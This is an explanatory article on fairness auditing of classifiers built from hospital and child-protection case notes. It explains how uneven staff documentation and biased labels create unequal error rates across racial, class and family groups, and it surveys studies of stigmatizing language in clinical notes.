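# Fairness auditing of classifiers trained on case records: how differences in the way groups are described lead to misclassification

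## Case records, classifiers and kinds of error

Fairness auditing of classifiers trained on case records checks whether software that sorts or scores people from staff notes makes more mistakes about some groups than about others. A classifier is a program that puts each record into a category, such as "opioid misuse" or "no opioid misuse", or gives it a risk score. Researchers have built or tested classifiers on the large collections of notes held by hospitals, child protection agencies and adult social services. The audits address a concern about differential documentation, which occurs when staff write different things about people from different groups whose true situation is the same. If nurses record drug use more readily for poor patients than for rich ones, a classifier that uses only the notes has different evidence for the two groups, and its error rates may differ too.

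### Who writes the notes

Documentation text is the free text that staff write about a person or family in a case record. The structured part of the record holds dates, codes and tick-boxes.

Doctors first kept clinical notes to track a patient's condition and to tell colleagues what they had done and thought. *Clinical Documentation in the 21st Century* (Kuhn, Basch and colleagues, 2015), a position paper of the American College of Physicians, describes how notes later gained other uses. Courts accept them as evidence, hospitals teach students from them, and insurers pay according to them. Notes grew longer as a result. Electronic systems also let staff carry old entries forward, so a phrase typed once can appear in many later notes.

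In child protection, caseworkers, supervisors and outside service providers write contact notes, which log phone calls, home visits and other dealings with a family. Field, Coston and colleagues studied all 3.1 million contact notes from one unnamed US county between about 2010 and 2020 in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services* (2023). The notes averaged about 157 words and punctuation marks each, and open cases averaged 128 notes. Much of the wording comes from clients and witnesses, whom the writers quote with or without quotation marks.

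For each investigation, the caseworker writes a summary that has to support a decision. Perron, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting substance-related problems in narrative investigation summaries of child abuse and neglect*, quote the Michigan policy requiring caseworkers to set out the evidence behind their finding, along with underlying family issues such as substance abuse or violence in the home. The summaries in that study averaged 472 words.

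When English social workers assess an older person who may need care, they write a "pen portrait" of the person's needs on the assessment form. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used such portraits from one London council.

AI tools now draft some of the text in case records. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that by June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals using the Epic record system had adopted tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the clinician to review. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that dozens of English councils are piloting the same kind of tool in care assessments. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) warns of serious consequences if social workers do not check the drafts properly.

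### What the software does with them

Some classifiers flag a problem that staff have already described in the file. Michigan's agency had no reliable count of families with drug or alcohol problems, and Perron and colleagues obtained one from the summaries in their 2019 study. Other classifiers predict a later event. The county that Field and colleagues studied scores each new referral from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the child will be removed from home within two years. The county's tool uses only structured data, and the researchers tested the effect of adding contact notes.

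Extraction tools pull out facts, such as the names of relatives who could take a child in. Summarising tools shorten a long file. Summaries raise the same fairness question as classifications, because a worker who reads the summary instead of the file bases decisions on what the summary includes.

The simplest method is a keyword rule. Perron and colleagues counted phrases such as "getting high" in each summary, subtracted the count of phrases such as "no drug use", and flagged the summary if the result was above zero. The rule's labels matched those of human readers on 78.3% of the test summaries.

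Logistic regression replaces the fixed rule with learned weights. The developer supplies past records, each with a label, which is the answer the classifier should give for that record. The program then finds a weight for every word, so that

probability of a problem = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

where each x is the count of one word and each b its weight. "Heroin" ends up with a large positive weight and "sobriety" perhaps with a negative one. On the Michigan summaries this reached 90.1% agreement. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, reached about 93%. Both methods ignore word order, apart from any short phrases that the developer chooses to count as units.

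Neural networks can take word order into account. A convolutional network, one common type, detects patterns in short stretches of text. Developers can also fine-tune a language model by taking one already trained on a large amount of general text and training it further on labelled records. Newer methods do not always perform better. When Field and colleagues compared four types of model on the child protection data, the random forest outperformed a convolutional network and a fine-tuned model, probably because fewer than 8,000 of the training records had notes attached.

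A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text and can classify, summarise or answer questions about a record. It needs no labelled examples, because the developer writes instructions, called a prompt, for it to apply. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small LLM, running on local machines, a prompt that defined seven types of substance and asked for the supporting phrases from each narrative. When the model named alcohol or opioids, a human reviewer agreed every time in a sample of 100 records for each. When it named inhalants, the reviewer agreed only 35% of the time. One of these mistakes came from a sentence about tubes for "inhaling or snorting drugs", where the drugs were cocaine and heroin.

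### From the bedside to the alert

Suppose a man comes to the University of Wisconsin's hospital with an infected wound and tells the emergency doctor that he injects heroin. The hospital runs a screener for opioid misuse, and *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023) describes each step that follows.

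If a doctor leaves a patient's heroin use out of her note and no colleague mentions it either, no later step can recover it. Every 15 minutes, a script collects new notes and passes them to a program that turns medical phrases into codes. "Heroin misuse" and "history of heroin misuse" have different codes. The hospital left out the program's module for negation, so a denial of drug use may produce the same code as an admission.

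A convolutional network then converts the codes into a probability. If the probability exceeds 0.05, an alert appears when a clinician opens the man's chart. The alert reads "This patient is at High Risk for Opioid Misuse", as a screenshot in UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* shows. The clinician may not realise that a predicted chance of one in twenty is enough to trigger it. The alert recommends a consultation with the addiction team, which the clinician can order or dismiss.

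*Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,328 alerts across 157 hospital stays during eight months of live use. Clinicians ordered the consultation directly from the alert in 34 of those stays, and dismissed 3,789 alerts without giving a reason. Because clinicians decide whether to act on an alert, an audit of the model alone covers only part of what happens to the patient. Most of the 47 studies in the review *Artificial Intelligence for Opioid Safety Surveillance from Clinical Text* did not reach live use and ran the software only on old records.

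The man in Wisconsin has no label; the network was trained on labels from earlier patients. Afshar, Sharma and colleagues trained it on 54,915 patients at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, where staff asked each patient about alcohol and drugs (*Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*, 2022). Anyone who reported drug use then took a standard questionnaire, the Drug Abuse Screening Tool, and a score above 2 counted as misuse. Staff entered the scores outside the notes, so the network could not simply find the answer in the text.

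The questionnaire also served as the reference standard, which an audit treats as correct when counting errors. It is good by the standards of this field, but it depends on what patients are willing to admit. If a patient hides his drug use from the interviewer and the screener correctly flags him, the audit records an error.

Other studies test their software against weaker standards. In the Michigan study, trained readers decided from the summary itself whether the family had a substance-related problem. This shows whether the software agrees with a careful reader, but not how many problems the caseworker never recorded. Perron and colleagues acknowledge that no model of this kind could detect those problems.

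The county's risk score uses a proxy label, a recorded decision or event that stands in for the true state. In this case, the label is removal from home, and the true state is serious maltreatment. But the agency and the courts decide which children are removed. A child who was harmed but stayed at home counts as a negative, and if the agency removes children from some groups more readily, the label reflects that difference.

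### Four measures of error

When Afshar and colleagues validated the screener in Chicago, it caught 87% of opioid misuse cases at a cutoff of 0.05. At that cutoff, 76% of its flags were correct, and it would raise 26 alerts per 1,000 patients. These figures imply roughly the following counts.

| Per 1,000 patients | Opioid misuse | No opioid misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 6 | 26 |
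| Not flagged | 3 | 971 | 974 |
| Total | 23 | 977 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier misses, which here is 3 out of 23, or 13%. Many papers report its complement, called sensitivity or recall, which is 87%.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the classifier flags. Here it flags 6 out of 977, a rate of 0.6%. Specificity is one minus this rate.

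Precision, or positive predictive value in medical papers, is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Here that is 20 out of 26, or about 77% with these rounded counts.

The last two are easy to confuse because both involve the same six people. The false positive rate is their share of everyone without the condition, while precision is the share of all flags that are correct. Precision therefore falls when a condition is rare, even if the classifier works as well as before. With a tenth as many cases and the same two error rates, the screener would find 2 patients and still wrongly flag 6 people, for a precision of 25%. Perron and colleagues partly attribute their poor result for inhalant use to its rarity.

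Calibration is agreement between the predicted risk and the observed frequency of the outcome. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the condition. The table cannot show this, because a patient at 6% and a patient at 90% both count as flagged. One common check is to regress outcomes on predictions, where perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The opioid screener had a slope of 0.94 and an intercept of 0.08 after its developers adjusted the scores to the changed mix of patients in 2020. Field and colleagues instead sorted children into 20 bands by predicted risk and plotted the share in each band whom the agency later removed from home.

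These numbers depend on where the model is used as well as on the model itself. In a trial run on 100 hospital stays in Wisconsin, the same screener had a specificity of 92%, with a margin of error from 84% to 96%. At that rate it would raise nearly 80 false alerts per 1,000 patients, compared with the 6 implied by the Chicago figures. The sample was small, and in live use alerts appeared in only about 9 stays per 1,000, but the gap is still a reason to measure errors where staff will use the tool. When comparing groups, the most important measure depends largely on how each kind of error affects people.

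### Who bears the errors

The three patients the opioid screener missed probably lose the most. Unless a clinician notices the problem independently, they go home without a consultation or an offer of medication. Patients with opioid use disorder often leave hospital before they see an addiction specialist, and Afshar and colleagues cite research that links such departures to a tenfold rise in overdose rates. The six wrongly flagged patients have a misleading warning on their charts. A clinician can dismiss it, but the developers considered the risk of stigma when they chose between models.

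A false alarm does much more harm in child protection than in many other settings. Field and colleagues flagged the top quarter of scores because that share matched the county's threshold for mandatory investigation. A caseworker therefore interviews a wrongly flagged family's relatives and other contacts, often over weeks, and the family may lose the child. A missed case can leave a child in danger. These two errors seem hard to rank in general, but agencies implicitly rank them when they set a threshold.

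The harm from extraction and summary tools is less visible. If an extraction tool misses a grandmother's name, a child who needs a home that night may be placed with strangers. Councils allocate care according to need, so, as Rickman points out, a woman could receive fewer services if a summary understates her illness.

### How records describe race, class and family

An audit has to sort people into groups before it can compare errors, and the usual sources of group labels are imperfect. Race recorded by staff, as in the county's child protection data, is the race that a worker perceived or entered. These data list 47.3% of clients on referrals as white, 33.7% as black and 11.1% as unknown or not asked. Field and colleagues assigned a race to a family only if more than half of its listed members shared one, which left out many families with mixed or missing entries.

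Self-reported race is the patient's own answer, and the Chicago validation of the opioid screener used it. It can differ from the race that staff record for the same person. Staff-recorded race suits studies of how workers write about people they see as black or white, since the workers' perception would shape the wording. Self-reported race is a better guide to which communities the errors affect.

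Case records rarely include a person's social class, so researchers use stand-ins. In US hospitals the usual stand-in is whether the patient has public insurance for people on low incomes, private insurance or none. The study of the screener in live use adjusted its results for insurance status. Another stand-in is area deprivation, a score for the neighbourhood around a person's address based on measures such as income, employment and housing. Every household in the area gets the same score, whatever its circumstances.

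The usual measure of family type is household composition, meaning how many adults and children live together and whether one parent, two parents or other relatives are raising the children. Child protection agencies keep lists of the people involved in a case, but Field and colleagues note that the county's lists are not always up to date. An auditor who relies on them may put a child in the wrong group before counting any errors.

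## How uneven description produces uneven error

A classifier that never receives a person's race or class can still make more mistakes about one group than another, because it works only from what staff wrote. Suppose Y is the true state, such as whether a family has a substance problem (1 for yes, 0 for no), A is the group, and X is the text. P(X | Y, A) is the probability of each possible text given the true state and the group.

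A classifier without access to A is a fixed rule that divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it does not. Its false negative rate for group a is the total probability of the unflagged texts among people in that group who have the condition:

The false negative rate (FNR) for group a is the sum of P(x | Y = 1, A = a) over every text x that the classifier does not flag, where Y = 1 means the case is actually positive and A is the group it belongs to.

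The false positive rate is the corresponding sum for Y = 0 over the flagged texts. The rule is the same for everyone, so group affects the error rates only through the probabilities of the texts. If P(X | Y) is identical in the two groups, each error rate must be the same in both. If it depends on A, the error rates can differ, as *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) also notes, but they do not have to. For example, staff might write "mum" about one group and "mother" about the other, but a classifier that gives both words the same weight would make the same errors as if staff had used one word for both groups.

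Medical imaging has the same problem. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) call it a presentation disparity, which occurs when the same condition produces different features in different groups. They distinguish it from a prevalence disparity, where the condition is more common in one group, and an annotation disparity, where people label the groups by different criteria. Some presentation disparities come from real differences between the groups. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. Likewise, if substance problems mostly involve heroin in one group and alcohol in the other, accurate notes about the two groups will differ, and a classifier may detect the heroin problems more easily. Unequal error rates alone therefore do not prove differential documentation.

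### Five ways the text can differ

Caseworkers may leave out a fact more often for one group than for another. Suppose two mothers drink heavily. One caseworker writes "Mother has been drinking most days since March" and another writes "Mother has been struggling since March". A classifier can detect the drinking only where the caseworker mentions it. If caseworkers use the vaguer sentence more often for wealthy families, the classifier will miss heavy drinking more often among wealthy mothers.

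Such gaps can be large, at least in structured fields. In *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022) counted the primary care patients in two US health systems who had any family history of cancer on file. In the Utah system, 42.8% of White patients had an entry, compared with 17.3% of Black patients. The figures were 40.0% for English speakers and 18.4% for Spanish speakers. A missing entry can mean that no relative had cancer, that the patient did not know, or that nobody asked.

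A missing entry is weaker evidence of low risk in a group whose histories are less complete. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested how this affects a prediction model, using survey data from 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. A known family history of colorectal cancer was associated with 74% higher odds of developing the disease within ten years among White participants, but made no detectable difference among Black participants. A model without race used one weight for family history for everyone, equivalent to 26% higher odds, and underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised the Black share of the people in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Incomplete histories probably explain only part of that change, since Black participants also had a somewhat higher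 cancer rate for other reasons.

An added negative remark produces false positives. Suppose two fathers come to an evening meeting after a night shift, and neither uses drugs. The worker writes "Father was tired" about one and "Father was drowsy and may have been under the influence" about the other. Closer observation can have a similar effect, even without ill will. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of a factory where managers monitor one group of workers more strictly. The managers will record more mistakes by that group, which then appears to justify monitoring it even more. Families in shelters are probably in a similar position, because more professionals see them every day.

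Staff can also record the same fact in different words. If a mother says she hit her son with a belt, one note might read "Mother stated that she spanked him" and another "Mother informed worker that she whooped him". Field and colleagues found this contrast in the county's child protection notes, where "whooped" and "informed" were more typical of notes about black families than "spanked" and "stated". Some of the difference comes from the people workers quote, and notes about black families often contain African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary.

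It is hard to predict which group such wording will hurt. A keyword rule that lists "spanked" but not "whooped" would miss some black families, while a trained classifier might treat dialect as a warning sign. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies in which classifiers trained on common collections of abusive language were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The annotators who label the training data can cause part of this. In one experiment covered by the survey, annotators were less likely to call such tweets offensive once they knew which dialect the writer was probably using. This mechanism does not depend on the type of text, so it could also arise with case notes, although they are very different from tweets.

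The amount of text in a file can act as a risk signal. For example, two families may both be doing well, but one file contains "Home visit, no concerns" and the other contains "Home visit, no concerns. Called school, no concerns. Called grandmother, no concerns". In a logistic regression on word counts, every extra word adds its weight to the score. Agencies write more about families they worry about, so an ordinary word like "called" may get a small positive weight, and thirty such words can raise the score noticeably. More text also means more chances for a mistake. If each note independently has a 5% chance of containing a wrong remark about drugs, the chance of a false flag is 5% for a family with one note and about 40% for a family with ten.

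Even within one agency, the group with more text can differ between referrals and open cases. In the county data, referrals of black families had more words on average than those of white families (1,485 against 1,324), but open cases had fewer words per day for black families than for white families (51 against 70).

The last mechanism, group leakage combined with biased labels, can operate even when every note is accurate. Suppose two mothers look after their children equally well. One note reads "Mother brought the children by bus" and the other reads "Mother brought the children by car". Neither sentence is about risk, but taking the bus is some evidence of a low income. If the agency has removed children from poor families more readily in the past, and the classifier's label is removal, then "bus" helps to predict the label and training gives it a positive weight. The mother who took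 the bus gets a higher score, although nobody gave the model her income.

Deleting explicit mentions of the group may not solve this. The survey by Field, Waseem and colleagues cites a study of software that infers people's occupations from text. In that study, gender gaps remained after the researchers removed names and pronouns. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) examines the same question for race in clinical notes.

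Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much leakage matters. They used seven standard datasets, five of tables and two of medical images. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, such as a high income, to negative. They left the test data unchanged, trained one model on both groups, and compared the share of positive cases it found in each group. To measure leakage, they trained a second model to guess the group from the remaining features and scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

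| Dataset and group | Leakage (AUC) | Gap with correct labels | Gap with 20% of labels flipped | Gap with all labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The gaps are differences in the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate. In the employment data, the model could barely tell the groups apart, so the false labels lowered the true positive rate in both groups and the gap hardly grew. In the chest X-rays, the model could tell the groups apart almost perfectly, and the drop was in the mislabelled group. When the researchers removed the features that most revealed the group, the same share of false labels did less harm. None of the datasets was text, but text that reveals the group should make biased labels more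 harmful for the same reason.

### Two groups of a thousand families

Some arithmetic shows how these differences turn into error rates. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 families, 200 of whom have a substance problem. A classifier flags every note that mentions such a problem and no others. Staff record the problem for 90% of the affected families in group A and 70% in group B. They also wrongly record one for 5% of the unaffected families in A and 15% in B.

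| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem, flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Problem, not flagged | 20 | 60 |
| No problem, flagged | 40 | 120 |
| No problem, not flagged | 760 | 680 |
| False negative rate | 20/200 = 10% | 60/200 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 40/800 = 5% | 120/800 = 15% |
| Precision | 180/220 = 82% | 140/260 = 54% |
| Share flagged | 220/1,000 = 22% | 260/1,000 = 26% |

Both error rates are three times as high in group B, and nearly half of its flags are wrong. Yet the classifier flags similar shares of the two groups, 22% of A and 26% of B, because the omissions lower group B's flag rate and the false remarks raise it, so they largely cancel out. If staff wrongly recorded a problem for 10% of unaffected families in group B instead of 15%, both flag rates would be 22%, but B's false negative rate would still be three times A's. Comparing flag rates is easier because it needs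 no reference standard, but it can miss a large disparity in error rates.

Uneven description also harms calibration. A model whose only input is whether a note mentions a problem would give every flagged family a risk of 67%, the average over both groups, but the correct figures are 82% in A and 54% in B. It would give every unflagged family a risk of 5%, but the correct figures are 2.6% in A and 8.1% in B. As in the family history study, the absence of a recorded problem is weaker evidence of low risk in the group whose records are less complete.

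If the model were also given each family's group, it could correct these probabilities. It still could not identify the 60 families it misses in group B, because nothing in their notes distinguishes them from 680 unaffected families.

### When the labels share the error

To discover any of this, an auditor has to know which families really have a problem. Suppose instead that the agency pays annotators to read the same notes and label each family, and they carefully mark a problem whenever the note mentions one. They label 220 families as positive in group A and 260 in group B, and the classifier flags exactly the same families. The audit therefore counts the 60 missed families in group B as true negatives and the 120 wrongly flagged ones as true positives. The measured false negative and false positive rates are zero in both groups, so the classifier appears perfectly accurate and fair.

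Real annotators sometimes disagree with each other and with the software, so a real audit of this type would find some errors in reading the notes. Like the Michigan study, it would miss errors in writing them.

The audit would also make substance problems look more common in group B (26% against 22%), when the true share is 20% in both. Analysing the notes could not reveal this error, because the same notes would exist if staff recorded everything correctly and group B really had more problems. Jones and colleagues point out more generally that opposing causal explanations can always fit one dataset equally well. An auditor who picks a fairness measure is therefore assuming something about how the records were produced, whether or not she states it.

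Testing on held-out records does not help either. When the data are split at random, the test set has the same bias as the training set, so a measured disparity is hard to interpret. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) raise this objection to a study of medical classifiers that split its data this way.

Label bias occurs when labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. Annotators can introduce it by applying different standards or by relying on uneven notes. It can also come from a proxy label that depends on someone's decision, such as removal from home. Suresh and Guttag mention pain medication as a proxy for pain and arrest as a proxy for crime. Health care spending and visits cause similar problems as proxies for illness. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias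 and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes an algorithm that chose patients for additional services and used the amount of care they had received to measure how ill they were. The algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients, and some appeared ineligible despite having worse health.

A proxy can be inaccurate without being biased against any group, as when an agency overlooks 30% of maltreated children in every group. The proxy becomes biased when the share overlooked differs between groups.

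Label bias can hide a disparity, as it does with the annotators above, but it can also create a false one. Suppose a better classifier catches 80% of affected families and flags 10% of unaffected ones in both groups, and the label is now an agency decision. The agency identifies all 200 affected families in group A. In group B it identifies 140 and overlooks 60, for reasons unrelated to the text. The classifier flags 112 of the 140, so its measured false negative rate in group B is 20%, which is correct. But the 60 overlooked families are counted as unaffected, and the classifier flags 48 of them. Its measured false positive rate is therefore (80 + 48)/860, or 15%, instead of the true 10%. The audit would report that the classifier wrongly flags unaffected families more often in group B, even though its true error rates are the same in both groups.

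Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove a related result for decisions such as lending. If earlier decision makers failed to recognise a fixed share of the qualified people in a disadvantaged group, a rule that developers adjust to equalise true positive rates on the resulting labels will also equalise them in reality, but the same is not true of false positive rates. Different criteria still hold when the error is in the features instead of the labels, so an auditor needs some idea of where the error lies before choosing a measure.

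The proof assumes that the overlooked people resemble the recognised ones, and in case records they often will not. A vague note makes both the agency and the classifier more likely to overlook a family. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, drop this assumption and calculate the whole range of possible error rates. The simplest version of their method still assumes that every positive label is correct. In the example, the classifier misses 28 of the 140 identified families in group B, a measured false negative rate of 20%. The actual rate could be anywhere from 14% (28/200), if the classifier flags all 60 overlooked families, to 44% (88/200), if it flags none of them.

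Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. The data record new arrests, which can miss offences. The researchers considered a scenario in which white defendants had reoffended at the rate recorded for black defendants, and the gap in recorded rates came from offences that did not lead to arrest. Under most assumptions about which white defendants escaped arrest, the disparities in error were larger than the published ones. An audit that uses biased labels can therefore detect a disparity but underestimate its size.

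Developers sometimes respond to a measured gap by forcing error rates to be equal across groups. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows, in theory and in experiments, that such constraints can increase inequality if developers don't account for the uneven errors in the labels.

### Bias, variance and noise

Even with correct labels, the right remedy for a gap depends on its source. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide the gap into three parts. Suppose a developer trains the same type of model many times, each time on a new random sample of records, and takes the models' majority vote for each person.

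- Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the available information.
- Bias is the error that arises where the majority vote differs from that best prediction.
- Variance is the error that arises where an individual model differs from the majority vote.

"Bias" here is a statistical term and does not imply prejudice. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that the term is also confusing because researchers often use "label bias" for what this scheme would call unequal noise.

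For each group, the expected error is the sum of the parts, and the gap between the groups is

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|,

where N, B and V are the average noise, bias and variance in each group. The formula holds for false negative rates, false positive rates and overall error. With yes-or-no predictions, the averages use weights that can be negative, because a model that departs from a wrong majority vote is right. The parts can also offset each other, so a small gap does not guarantee that all three are small.

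In the example of the thousand families, the whole gap in error rates is noise. In both groups, a family is more likely than not to have a problem if its note mentions one, and unlikely to have one otherwise. Flagging every family whose note mentions a problem is therefore the best possible prediction, and it is wrong for 6% of families in group A and 18% in group B. The omissions follow a clear pattern, but they count as noise because no model that has only the notes can correct for them. More notes written in the same way would not change the error rates.

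Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without new information or predictions that are worse than the best possible for some people. To match the false negative rates at 30%, the agency would have to ignore 40 of the 180 correct flags in group A, which would help nobody in group B. The researchers consider such random changes ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

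Collecting new information can reduce noise. A hospital could ask every patient the same questions about drug use, so that the classifier no longer depends on what a doctor chose to write down. To find where this would help most, Chen and colleagues look for subgroups with unusually large gaps in error rates. One of their models used US census data to identify people who earned over $50,000. Among managers and executives, it missed 41% of the women who earned that much and 16% of the men. In other occupations the rates were closer, at 54% for women and 46% for men. The researchers suggest that the available data explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories might help.

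Variance usually shrinks as the training set grows. It is likely to be a large part of the problem when a group is small or its notes contain words that are rare elsewhere. A model trained on four instances of "whooped" may give the word almost any weight, but with four thousand instances the weight will probably be about right. Reducing statistical bias requires a more flexible model. A logistic regression on single words gives "using" the same weight in "using heroin" and "using the bus", so if one group's notes contain more of the harmless uses, that group will have more false positives. More data will not change this, but a model that takes word order into account might.

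A developer can estimate in advance whether more data would help. Chen and colleagues train the model on larger and larger portions of the existing data and fit a curve to each group's error:

error with n records = αn^(−β) + δ.

As n grows, the first term disappears, leaving δ, which combines noise and any bias that more data cannot remove. In the census data, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Extrapolating the curves to unlimited data gave remaining gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives. Such forecasts are rough because δ is hard to estimate from a limited sample.

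They also tried the method on text, predicting deaths in hospital from the early notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%), but the model's error rates for them were very different. White patients made up 71% of the sample and did not have the lowest error, so group size cannot be the whole explanation. Some gaps between groups narrowed with more training data. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

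Chen and colleagues left biased labels out of their analysis, and more data of the same kind is unlikely to fix that problem. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates job applicants and scores women too low. He also collects more examples of women, but this doesn't help because the labels are ratings by the same human assessors.

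Ceccon and colleagues found similar results in their experiments. With correct labels, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data made the gap significantly larger in only two of eight comparisons. With a fifth of that group's positive labels flipped, the gap was smaller without the group than with it in six of the eight, although most of these differences were within the margin of error. Representation may still matter for case records. A model trained on tables of income or employment data can learn much of what it needs about one group from the other, but a model trained only on case notes about white families will not learn what "whooped" means.

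## Comparisons of how groups are described in records

Since 2022, researchers have compared the wording of hospital notes about different groups of patients, in one case across 13 million notes. Most count stigmatizing language, which is wording that doubts, blames or belittles the person described, such as "claims" or "noncompliant". These counts capture only part of differential documentation, because they can detect a loaded word or an added negative remark but rarely a fact that a doctor left out. The researchers also seldom know the patients' true situation, so a difference in wording may come from a difference between the patients rather than from how staff write about them.

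### Race in hospital notes

Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, searched 48,651 admission notes from one large academic hospital for words such as "abuser", "refused" and "noncompliant". They took the words from published guidance on diabetes and addiction and from studies of chronic pain. They found at least one of these words in 2.5% of the notes. After adjustment for the patient's age, sex and language and for the type of clinician, notes about Black patients were 0.67 percentage points more likely to contain one than notes about White patients (confidence interval 0.15 to 1.18). Among patients with diabetes, the gap was 2.1 points after further adjustment for the severity of the disease. The gap did not come from a few clinicians. They also found no racial pattern in the neutral wording that the guidance recommends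 instead, which suggests that Black patients' notes did not simply contain more about these conditions.

The gap was much larger in *Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun, Oliwa and colleagues, 2022), which examined 40,113 notes about 18,459 patients at a Chicago hospital. The researchers chose 15 descriptors, such as "agitated" and "resist", and trained a classifier to tell whether each use was negative, positive or about something other than the patient. About 8% of patients had at least one negative descriptor. The odds of one appearing were 2.54 times as high in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients (confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24), after adjustment for age, sex, insurance, marital status, other illnesses and the place of treatment. Excluding patients with psychiatric or substance use diagnoses raised the ratio to 2.88.

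The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 4% of White patients' notes contained a negative descriptor, an odds ratio of 2.54 would mean that just under 10% of Black patients' notes did.

Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, looked only at whether clinicians believed their patients. They analysed 13,065,081 notes by 12,027 clinicians in one health system on the US East Coast. Their detector flags phrases that cast doubt on a patient's sincerity, such as "claims" or "insists", or on the patient's ability to give a reliable account, such as "poor historian". Only 0.82% of notes contained such a phrase. After adjustment, the odds of a note containing one were 1.29 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Phrases that support a patient's credibility, such as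 "good historian", were rarer, and the odds of a note containing one were 18% lower for Black patients.

Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, defined doubt far more broadly. Their 13 terms include "denies", "reports" and "states", because a doctor who writes that a patient "reports numbness" avoids vouching for it. At least one term appeared in 71% of 54,936 admission notes from three hospitals. The adjusted odds of a term appearing were 1.21 times as high for Black patients, and a difference remained when the researchers adjusted for note length.

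| Study | What the researchers counted | How common it was | Odds ratio, Black to White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Words from guidance on diabetes, addiction and pain | 2.5% of notes | About 1.27 |
| Sun and colleagues | 15 descriptors used negatively | 8.2% of patients | 2.54 |
| Beach and colleagues | Phrases that undermine credibility | 0.82% of notes | 1.29 |
| Lee and colleagues | 13 terms, including "denies" and "reports" | 71% of notes | 1.21 |

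Three of the four ratios lie between 1.2 and 1.3, although the language is almost a hundred times as common in one study as in another. The Chicago figure may be higher partly because Sun and colleagues gave each patient a separate baseline in their model, which tends to produce larger odds ratios than the population-average odds ratios that Beach and colleagues estimated.

Similar ratios can also correspond to very different gaps in the share of notes containing a term. In the credibility study, about 0.7% of White patients' notes contained an undermining phrase, so a ratio of 1.29 means roughly two extra notes per thousand. For a term that appears in 70% of White patients' notes, a ratio of 1.21 means about four extra notes per hundred. The second kind of difference would appear far more often in the data of a classifier that learns from word counts, even though "reports" is much milder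 than "claims".

### Findings against expectation

On the maternity wards of two hospitals in the northeastern US, Black patients were more likely than White patients to have both stigmatizing and positive language in their notes. Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, ran a detector over 206,248 notes about 18,646 patients. It found stigmatizing language for 54.9% of Black patients and 46.7% of White patients, and positive language for 64.9% of Black patients and 58.6% of White patients. After adjustment for patients' age, marital status, insurance and language, the odds ratios were 1.22 for stigmatizing language and 1.18 for positive language. The difference in positive language came from wording that presents the patient as making her own decisions, such as a note that she "prefers" one contraceptive.

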